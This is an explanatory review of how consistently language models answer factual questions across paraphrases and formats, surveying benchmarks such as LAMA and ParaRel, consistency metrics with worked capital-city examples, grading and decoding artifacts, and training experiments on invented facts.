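# Semantic stability of factual claims across paraphrases and question formats

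## What it means for a model to give the same answer

A language model is semantically stable, or semantically consistent, if it gives the same answer to a question however the question is worded or formatted. Models often lack this stability. For example, a model may correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but answer Sydney when the question is reworded, or label the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true.

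*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on carefully checked rewordings of factual and mathematical questions. Average scores typically moved by five percentage points or less, but in the worst case 23% of individual questions received a different grade after rewording. The averages moved little because the questions a model got right only after rewording roughly offset those it got wrong only after rewording. The strongest model tested, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer systems, though *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports sensitivity to phrasing in frontier models too.

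### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. After the question, "Charles" should be a likely next token, and once "Charles" has joined the text, "Darwin" should be. The probability of a longer answer is the product of such steps. If x is the question and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer y, then

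P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

A language model produces probabilities, and someone has to choose how to turn them into a reply. That choice affects how stable the model looks.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. The same model given the same text always produces the same string, which makes the method attractive for tests. Sampling is more common in everyday use because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. It draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different replies. The temperature setting determines how strongly sampling favours the top token. The program divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with four tokens, the top one has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and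 0.95 at 0.1.

An evaluator can also skip generation, supply a few candidate answers, compute P(y | x) for each and take the one with the highest probability. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and its complications. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which favors short answers. Some evaluators correct for this by dividing the log probability by the answer's length; others subtract the log probability the answer would have without the question. The evaluator must also decide whether to score an option's text or only its letter, which is easier to predict, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Option scoring, greedy decoding and sampling all remain in use, and the evaluations in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How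 to Evaluate?* (2026) use all three.

A model's score can differ greatly between question formats. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on one set of school science questions in two common formats. It scored 50.1% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts and 72.4% when the prompt displayed lettered options. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2% to 25.9% with the same change, about what random guessing among four options would give.

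Even with the method fixed, a reply gives only coarse information about the model's probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra a probability of 0.55 and Sydney 0.45. Greedy decoding will always return Canberra, while sampling at temperature 1 will return Sydney about 45 times in 100, even if the question stays the same. If a new wording shifts the probabilities to 0.48 and 0.52, the greedy answer flips even though the probabilities have barely changed. A fall in Canberra's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 is a much bigger change, but it leaves the greedy answer the same.

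Models also differ in their training. A pretrained (or base) model has learned only to predict the next token in text, so it may well continue a question with another question. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. A later stage, alignment, trains it on people's preferences between responses. Evaluators mostly score pretrained models by the probabilities they assign to given answers, and grade the replies that instruction-tuned and aligned models generate.

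Reasoning models generate and compare several outcomes before selecting a final answer, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) splits the output into a final answer and the reasoning trace that leads to it. The stability of a factual claim depends only on the final answer, so two wordings of a question about Australia's capital get the same answer if both lead to Canberra, even when their reasoning traces are quite different.

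### One fact in four versions

Sydney is larger and more famous than Canberra, which makes it the natural wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital. A person could ask for this fact in at least four ways:

1. Plain question: What is the capital of Australia?
2. Reworded question: Which city serves as Australia's capital?
3. Four options: What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth
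4. True/false statement: The capital of Australia is Canberra. True or false?

The right replies are "Canberra", "Canberra", "B" and "True". They all commit the model to the same claim, mostly in different words. The usual way to write the requirement is

f(x) = f(T(x)),

where x is a question, f(x) is the model's answer to it and T is a change that preserves meaning. Software testers already used relations like this for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought them to language systems as "invariance tests". A review of the field by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), *Consistency in Language Models*, gives essentially the same equation for semantic consistency, but its authors found no agreed definition of consistency in general. Part of the trouble is that both T and the equals sign are open to interpretation.

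De Zarzà and colleagues require of T that any correct solution to the original problem remain correct for the changed one, and vice versa. Rewording the plain question easily meets that condition. The multiple-choice and true/false versions are less straightforward because they show the model the word "Canberra". In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's confidence that a statement it is shown is true from its confidence that it will answer a question correctly. A person can recognise a name without being able to recall it, and something similar could be true of a model. So a model contradicts itself if it answers "Canberra" to the plain question and then picks A from the list, but not necessarily if it fails the plain question and then picks B.

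The equals sign can mean that two replies are the same string, make the same claim, or receive the same grade. These come apart quickly:

| Reply to the plain question | Reply to the reworded question | Same string | Same claim | Same grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | It's Canberra. | no | yes | yes, both right |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | no | no |
| Sydney | Melbourne | no | no | yes, both wrong |
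| Sydney | Sydney | yes | yes | yes, both wrong |

Comparing strings is easy and works tolerably when the model fills a blank with one word. It is too strict for free text, as *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) argues in proposing a test of equivalent meaning instead. Biderman and colleagues call deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing the Key Problem of evaluation, since the best automatic tools for doing so are the models being tested.

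Comparing grades probably understates how often a model's claim changes. Faghih and colleagues sort factual replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model that changes its answer for Australia's capital from Sydney to Melbourne counts as stable, because both answers are incorrect.

Comparing claims comes closest to the purpose of the requirement, but it also needs care. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one and then the other has made two true, compatible claims. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, exclude relations like this, which allow several correct answers, when they measure consistency. They also don't treat a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces. True/false replies can be incomplete, since "False" in reply to the fourth version rejects Canberra without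 naming another city.

The stricter definition in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a consistent model to assign the same confidence to a claim under every equivalent wording of the question and of the answer. The drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 for Canberra would violate this requirement, even though f(x) = f(T(x)) still holds under greedy decoding.

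The equation assumes that f(x) has a single value, which is no longer true when outputs are sampled. Novikova and colleagues separate studies that vary the input from studies that draw several outputs for one input, and they warn that a high temperature may artificially inflate inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues avoid this by using deterministic decoding. De Zarzà and colleagues instead include the unchanged problem among their transformations, which gives them a baseline for how much replies vary by chance.

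### Language models as knowledge bases

The issue came to prominence around 2019, when researchers began to ask whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which turns each triple into a fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, sentence like "Dante was born in ___". The paper defines knowing a fact as predicting the missing word. Each model ranked the same vocabulary of about 21,000 single tokens, and the main score was the share of facts for which the correct token ranked first.

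The best model was BERT-large, which fills a blank using the words on both sides of it. On T-REx, a collection of Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.3% on relations with many possible answers on both sides. Software that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8% overall. BERT nearly matched it, which was striking because nobody had trained BERT to store facts. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might simply have learned which words tend to occur together.

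"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses a single template for each relation it tests and acknowledges that other templates would give better or worse results. It defends this choice by treating the score as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. A conventional knowledge base also accepts only one form of query. If it stores a relation as "works-for", a request for "is-working-for" returns nothing.

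The defence works for counting successes, but the comparison with a database does not hold for failures. A database returns no answer to a query it does not recognise, whereas a language model returns one anyway, perhaps Sydney, which looks like evidence against the first answer. The defence also gives up one of the main attractions of using a model as a knowledge base. As Elazar and colleagues point out, people can query a model in ordinary language, and so they expect queries with the same intent to get the same result.

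Petroni and colleagues made a first check of how wording affects a model's answers. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences expressing each fact, masked the answer and recorded how highly each model ranked it. The rankings varied least for BERT and one version of ELMo, an older model. These models were also the most likely to have been trained on the sentences, so the result may partly reflect memorised text. They left a proper measurement of the effect of different templates to later work.

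Jiang (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, showed that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the template. "Obama is a ___ by profession" may fail where "Obama worked as a ___" succeeds. Searching automatically for better prompts and combining their answers raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%, so at least some of the earlier errors came from the wording of the prompts. Other findings cast doubt on the correct answers. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, describes experiments in which BERT's accuracy fell steeply after researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to the prompts, and others in which BERT could guess answers from shallow cues in the wording. Elazar and colleagues then measured agreement directly, using a collection of reworded templates called ParaRel.

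### Steady and wrong

Consistent answers need not be correct, as Elazar and colleagues point out. One of their baselines always gives the most common answer in the data for each relation, whatever the subject, and it scores 100% on consistency but 23.1% on accuracy. Similarly, a program that answered "Sydney" to every question would always satisfy f(x) = f(T(x)). By comparison, BERT-large gave the same answer to 61.1% of pairs of rewordings and was right on 48.1% of the original templates. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) makes the same point about language-understanding tasks, where high consistency is no reason to trust a model if its accuracy is very low.

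Invariance therefore needs a second requirement, that the answer change when the question's meaning does. A program that always gives the same answer fails this requirement. A model that names Vienna as the capital of Austria, Paris for France and Sydney for Australia, under every wording, meets both requirements but is wrong about Australia. One could reasonably say that it holds a false belief, unlike a model that alternates between Canberra and Sydney. A user who asks only once and gets "Sydney" cannot tell which kind of model gave the answer.

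Correct answers are ambiguous in a similar way. If someone asks a model once for the capital of Australia and it replies "Canberra", that answer may reveal what the model holds about Australia or only how it responds to that wording. Mahaut and colleagues regard rewording as the key test of whether a model has encoded a fact independently of particular sentences or has memorised sentences that assert it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes the more modest position that it is hard to determine directly whether a model "knows" a fact, but that disagreement among answers to reworded questions is a practical sign of instability.

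## Measuring whether rewording changes the answer

To test whether wording changes a model's answers, a researcher needs several versions of each question, a reply to every version and a rule for comparing the replies. A mistake in writing the versions, collecting the replies or comparing them can make a stable model look unstable.

### From one question to a set of grades

Faghih and colleagues took factual questions from SimpleQA, which asks for short facts with a single answer, and TruthfulQA, which asks about things people often get wrong. For mathematics they used GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH-500. Their procedure runs as follows:

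1. Generate rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question several times. Each request carries a hint about structure (reorder the clauses, use a synonym) or tone (formal, casual, polite).
2. Filter near-copies. The overlap between two versions is the number of words they share, divided by the length of the shorter one. Only rewordings with an overlap below 0.8 stay in.
3. Check equivalence. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether both versions ask for exactly the same information. A smaller model, trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, must also find that each version implies the other.
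4. Query. The model under test answers every version with deterministic decoding.
5. Grade. Four language models compare each factual reply with a reference answer and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counts only if at least three of them agree, including both OpenAI models on the panel.
6. Compare the grades within each set.

"So what is the capital of Australia?" contains every word of the plain question, so the filter in step 2 removes it. "What is Australia's financial capital?" passes that filter, but its answer is Sydney. Step 3 is meant to catch questions like this.

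Five people then judged about 1,250 question pairs by hand. They agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% of pairs from SimpleQA, 98.0% from TruthfulQA and 92.4% from GSM8K. Most benchmarks are checked less carefully. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) surveyed eight benchmarks, some with only one wording per problem, and found none with verified logical equivalence.

### Five capitals in five wordings

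Suppose a model answers questions about five capitals, each in an original wording and four rewordings.

| Country (capital) | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (Paris) | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Australia (Canberra) | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Turkey (Ankara) | Istanbul | Ankara | Ankara | Istanbul | Ankara |
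| Canada (Ottawa) | Ottawa | Toronto | Toronto | Ottawa | Toronto |
| Brazil (Brasília) | Rio | São Paulo | Rio | São Paulo | Rio |

Elazar and colleagues measure paraphrase consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer. A question with n wordings has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five wordings make ten. For France, all ten pairs agree. For Australia, four of the five replies are Canberra, which makes six agreeing pairs. Turkey, Canada and Brazil each have three matching replies and two of another kind that match each other, which makes 3 + 1 = 4 agreeing pairs. In total, 28 of the 50 pairs agree, or 56%.

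Faghih and colleagues mostly compare grades. Their main measures give these values for the five capitals:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of original wordings answered correctly | 3/5 = 60% |
| Average accuracy | Share of all replies that are correct | 14/25 = 56% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Share of questions whose most common grade is "correct" | 3/5 = 60% |
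| Mismatch rate | Share of questions where the original wording's grade differs from the most common one | 2/5 = 40% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | Among questions answered correctly in the original wording, share with a wrong majority | 1/3 = 33% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Among questions answered wrongly in the original wording, share with a correct majority | 1/2 = 50% |
| Correct on all wordings | Share of questions with no wrong reply | 1/5 = 20% |
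| Correct on at least one wording | Share of questions with any correct reply | 4/5 = 80% |

Original accuracy and majority-vote accuracy are the same because the majority vote is right on Turkey, where the original answer was wrong, and wrong on Canada, where the original answer was right. The mismatch rate counts both changes. Nothing in the second table reflects the variation in the model's answers for Brazil, which are split between two wrong cities. If paraphrase consistency compared grades (correct or incorrect) instead of cities, all ten of Brazil's pairs would agree and the total would rise from 56% to 68%.

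The last two measures also depend on the number of wordings. A model with a 95% chance of getting each wording right, independently of the others, will get all of five wordings right 77% of the time, but all of twenty only 36% of the time. Its chance of being right at least once rises with each added wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect: the number of distinct answers grew as the number of rewordings increased from none to five. Paraphrase consistency has no such built-in trend because it averages over pairs.

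### ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel largely by hand in 2021. It covers 38 relations with 328 patterns, such as "X premiered on Y" and "X originally aired on Y". They started from the LAMA templates, then added the correct prompts from Jiang's automatically collected set, phrasings they found by searching Wikipedia, and some of their own. Two more experts corrected the result. Graduate students then judged a sample of pairs, agreeing with the experts on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the control pairs, which had different meanings.

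Each model chose its answer from a list of candidates for the relation (only cities for a birthplace, for example). This made the task easier, so consistency would probably have been lower without the list.

BERT-large had 48.1% accuracy on the original templates and 61.1% consistency, but it was right on every pattern for only 29.5% of facts. The constant-answer baseline never changes its reply, so it scores 23.1% on both measures of correctness. BERT-large therefore beats it by 25 points on the original templates, but by only about six when every pattern must be right.

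Consistency varied widely between relations. BERT-large was 92% consistent on "capital of" and 44% on "owned by". It was also more consistent on facts it got right with at least one pattern (65%) than on facts it never got right (48%).

### Steady averages over unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues moved the test from one-word blanks to free-text answers and to newer models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama models, Qwen-2.5 7B and six Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. These are some of their results on SimpleQA, in per cent:

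| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, majority vote | Not attempted, original wording | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 55.8 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 62.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 97.1 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly moves, yet its grade changes on 13.9% of questions. The majority vote was wrong on 11.3% of the questions the model answered correctly in the original wording and right on 7.2% of the rest. Out of 1,040 questions, that is about 45 correct answers lost and 46 gained, so the losses and gains nearly cancel. GPT-4.1 was right on every wording for 25.0% of questions and on at least one wording for 49.2%, so for roughly a quarter of the questions its success depended on the phrasing.

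GPT-4.1's 45 losses and 46 gains account for only 91 of its roughly 145 mismatches. In the other 54 or so, it went from a wrong answer to no answer or the reverse. For weak models, almost all mismatches are of this kind. Qwen-3 1.7B answered about 11 of 1,026 questions correctly in the original wording, and only about 11 of its roughly 224 mismatches involved a correct answer on either side. The rest show that wording affected whether it answered, which is a real form of instability but weak evidence of whether the model holds a fact.

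Abstention also explains the lowest mismatch rate in the table, that of Qwen-2.5 7B, which declined to answer 97.1% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini has half the mismatch rate of GPT-4.1 for a different reason. It attempted nearly every question and got about 80% of them wrong. A mismatch rate of 6.9% could come from a model that repeats one error or from one that makes a new error each time.

For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues also compared the answers themselves, which gives an idea of how often an answer changes without changing the grade. They calculated the chance that two randomly drawn wordings of a problem would produce different results. On MATH-500, this chance for Llama-3 8B was 0.11 when they compared grades and 0.45 when they compared numerical answers. For GPT-4.1, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.05, because the model made few errors. They did not make this comparison for facts, but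 a weak model's factual claims presumably also change more often than its grades.

GPT-4.1 was more consistent on the other benchmarks, with mismatch rates of 9.1% on TruthfulQA, 4.9% on MATH-500 and 3.1% on GSM8K. Part of the difference between facts and mathematics comes from the grading, because mathematical answers were marked either right or wrong, which leaves fewer ways to disagree than the three grades used for facts.

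Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger Qwen-3 models were more accurate and more consistent than smaller ones, and both measures improved when the models reasoned at length before answering. On factual questions, the effect of reasoning was mixed. It cut the mismatch rate of Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0%. On SimpleQA it raised the rate for the three largest models, for example from 15.0% to 20.5% for Qwen-3 32B. The comparison is rough because the results with reasoning cover fewer questions (840 instead of 1,024 for the 32B model).

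### Newer models and harsher tests

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much wider swings. They tested eight open-weight models with about 20 rewordings per problem. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-OSS-20B scored 81.2% on the original wordings. It answered 23.4% of questions correctly under every wording and 97.0% under at least one.

The gap is so wide partly because the test uses twenty wordings, which give a model more chances to answer wrongly than eight or nine would. They also give it more chances to answer correctly by luck. Someone guessing at random among four options each time would be right at least once in twenty tries on 99.7% of questions. Some of the changes are also doubtful as paraphrases, since they remove content or add ambiguity. A language model checked whether a reader would still reach the same answer, but a rewording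 can pass that check without asking the same question. Thakur and colleagues did not compare the language model's judgments with human ones.

Repeating the test with other models as generator, validator and judge lowered the average share of problems that a model got right originally but wrong on some rewording, from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The order of the models from most to least fragile barely changed, so the ranking seems more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

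Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more accuracy from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this difference follows from the models' starting accuracy, since a model that is right on 95% of the original wordings can gain at most five percentage points but can lose up to 95.

Thomas and Thomas asked models to judge whether mathematical theorems were true or false. To separate fragility from accuracy, they looked only at 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording. At least one rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9% of these theorems and DeepSeek V3's on 4.7%. The two models' overall accuracy was much closer, at 86% and 96.4% respectively. Rewording thus seems to expose a difference that accuracy understates. However, every theorem in the set is true, so a model that always agreed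 would get a perfect score.

### Faulty rewordings

Some rewordings change the question, so a different answer is not an error. Thomas and Thomas found many such cases in their own data, even though GPT-4o had been told to preserve the answer when it wrote the rewordings. They audited 15 rewordings from the category that replaced logical connectives (for example, "if and only if" with "exactly when"), and 7 were incorrect.

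They found the errors by looking for rewordings that most models failed after passing the original. If six of nine models fail the same rewording, the fault is more likely in the question than in the models. The method takes little work, but it would also flag a correct rewording that is hard for every model, so someone still has to read the flagged cases.

Thomas and Thomas then applied the method to MathCheck, a published benchmark, and found faulty rewordings in four of 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A few bad items can therefore change the ranking of models with similar scores.

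Faghih and colleagues tested their GSM8K rewordings by also requiring GPT-5 to confirm each one. Agreement with human judges rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, while GPT-3.5's stayed near 12.7%. The overall pattern survives, as they conclude, but the stricter check removed a third to a half of the little instability the strongest models had shown on GSM8K. The effect on SimpleQA is probably smaller, since human judges had accepted nearly all of those rewordings.

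### Rigid and unreliable grading

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are graded. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. When they graded answers by the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote out its answer and another language model compared it with the reference, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

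This is strong evidence against rigid scoring, but only indirect evidence about the effect of rewording questions, because the templates changed the instructions and the format of the options but not the question itself. On SimpleQA, the only change was an opening line such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question."

Hua and colleagues also measure sensitivity by how much average accuracy varies, which hides flips that cancel out. For their human-graded sample, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The grade was the same every time for 73% of the questions overall, 88% of those from SimpleQA, and 52% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. About a quarter of the questions therefore changed grade at least once, even though people did the grading and the question's wording stayed the same. Hua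 and colleagues still take the result as a sign that templates matter little.

*JudgeSense* (2026) replies to Hua and colleagues that a language model used as a judge may simply take on the sensitivity to wording itself, so researchers need to measure how sensitive it is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured this on a small scale by rewording the judge's instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both versions for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did for seven. But deciding which of two responses is better is much harder than checking a short fact against a reference answer. On SimpleQA, the judge used by Hua and colleagues agreed with people almost perfectly.

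Even rare grading errors can distort some of the measures. Suppose a grader misjudges 2% of replies at random. Over nine wordings, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, so a model that never changed its answer would appear to do so on about one question in six. The mismatch rate is much less affected, because a single error rarely changes the majority answer. In this example, normally only an error on the original wording would register as a mismatch, and that happens 2% of the time. Requiring three of four graders to agree should reduce the problem further.

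Rewording a prompt can also change the style of the reply. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small models tasks that called for a bare label or a single choice. When they reworded the prompts, the models often replied in conversational prose, and only about 22% of the replies contained the correct label as a whole word. Software that looks for an exact match would mark the rest wrong, whether they gave a wrong answer, expressed the right answer in different words, or didn't answer at all.

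### Asking the identical question again

A model may also change its answer even when the question stays the same. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of one prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of it. Disagreement between versions must exceed disagreement between repeated runs to be evidence that wording matters.

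If the earlier probabilities of 0.55 for Canberra and 0.45 for Sydney hold under every wording, two sampled replies will differ with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%. The model's paraphrase consistency would then be about 50%, even though wording had no effect on its answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should compare any effect of a changed prompt with a reference distribution, and it uses repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt as one check.

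Deterministic decoding is the usual remedy, but it is imperfect. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that the same prompt can produce different output even at temperature zero because of parallel processing on graphics processors, and that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

Larger models answer much more consistently when a question is repeated. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times and counted the model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers were the same. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of general-knowledge questions and Llama-3.3 70B on 98%. At a temperature of 1, the figures were 50% and 94%. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the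 same answer all five times on 92.8% of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, while small models did so on 35–45%.

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked both models each of 15 questions about bird flu 30 times, then asked the questions again in five versions that prescribed different styles of reasoning, such as "Think step by step". Both models scored between 0.93 and 0.97 for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 appeared more consistent across versions than across identical repeats.

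That odd result probably comes from the method. For the reworded questions, Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the 30 replies to each version before comparing versions, which cancels out most of the random variation, but for the repeats they compared single replies. They also measured similarity with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two long replies about bird flu can have similar embeddings and still disagree on whether the virus passes through breast milk. The high scores therefore show that the replies covered much the same topics, but not that they made the same claims.

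*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers repeated the identical request ten times, and 0.52 when they reworded the robot's instruction. Judging a video is quite different from recalling a fact, so the ratio may not carry over, but the design would work equally well for factual questions.

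Neither Faghih and colleagues nor Thakur and colleagues report such a baseline. Their deterministic decoding should remove most random variation. But Faghih and colleagues ran the GPT models through OpenAI's API, so some of GPT-4.1's 13.9% mismatch rate could still be due to chance.

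## Why rewording changes the answer

Language models learn facts from text, so training first teaches them how particular sentences continue. A model that has often read "The capital of Australia is Canberra" could learn to complete that sentence and still fail to answer "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" This is hard to test with models trained on the internet, because the second question may also have been in the training data. Several groups have therefore trained small models on invented facts, so that they can control how each fact is worded.

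### Facts learned in one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one sentence each on birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a model from scratch on all the biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, and finally asked it about the other half. By then the model had seen plenty of questions, and it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. Its success depended on how much the biographies varied:

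| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Sentence order also mattered. If the employer always comes fifth, the model can predict it from the four facts before it, but a question supplies only the person's name. When trained on a single biography per person, the model did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Part of the failure therefore comes from questions leaving out the facts that preceded the answer in the biography.

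The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* by fine-tuning three existing models, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, on facts about 10,000 invented people. The models stored the biographies under both methods, but mixed training raised accuracy on unseen questions by over 38 percentage points. It seems to have tied each fact more closely to the person's name and the type of fact, which are all that a question provides.

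Going from a statement to a question is a bigger change than most rewordings. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested smaller steps. They taught two copies of a model 1,000 invented capitals, one copy only through statements ("The capital of A is B") and the other through five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then learned another 1,000 capitals, this time only as statements. These are the percentages of the new capitals they recalled:

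| Request | Copy that had seen only statements | Copy that had seen five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies received the same training on the new capitals, so the differences between them must come from their earlier training. That training helped even when its content was false. A model first trained on data that paired every country with another country's capital still recalled 68% of the new capitals, averaged over the two requests that end in a colon.

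The last words before the answer had the most influence. Jang and colleagues compared sixteen forms of the request and found that accuracy rose from 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence to 97% when the final four did. This may be why "X's capital is", an ordinary rewording, failed almost completely. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made no difference.

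Most of these results come from a model with 410 million parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer and larger model, answered correctly in the list form ("- Capital of X:") 60% of the time without special preparation. Today's large models are trained on many questions in many forms, so they are unlikely to fail this completely on a well-known capital. The explanation is more plausible for obscure facts that appear in only a few texts.

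Repeating a fact in training can make a model sensitive to rewording, but it does not always do so. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the number of templates in which each fact appeared and found that too few could harm recall in new contexts. But in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that learned from repeated statements stayed accurate on reworded questions, though they struggled to apply a fact or combine it with others.

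### Synonyms, grammar and layout

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested whether a change of words or a change of grammar does more harm. In one version of each question, a language model replaced words with synonyms. In the other it kept the words and rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive. They ran 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD, where the answer is in a Wikipedia passage, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical questions with free-text answers. The average losses were:

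| Test | Synonyms | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (percentage points of accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (points of word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammar. Their example from MMLU suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the synonym version replaced a technical term. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory. The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too, and listed it next to "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit". The grammatical version left the options unchanged.

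On SQuAD, the instructions protected the answer in the passage from any change, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than changes in grammar. The comparison is imperfect because SQuAD requires less recall, but the large loss on MMLU probably reflects damaged terminology as well as sensitivity to words. Damaged terminology could also help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) and less on the other two tests, since removing a term like "hierarchy of needs" doesn't hurt a model that never knew it.

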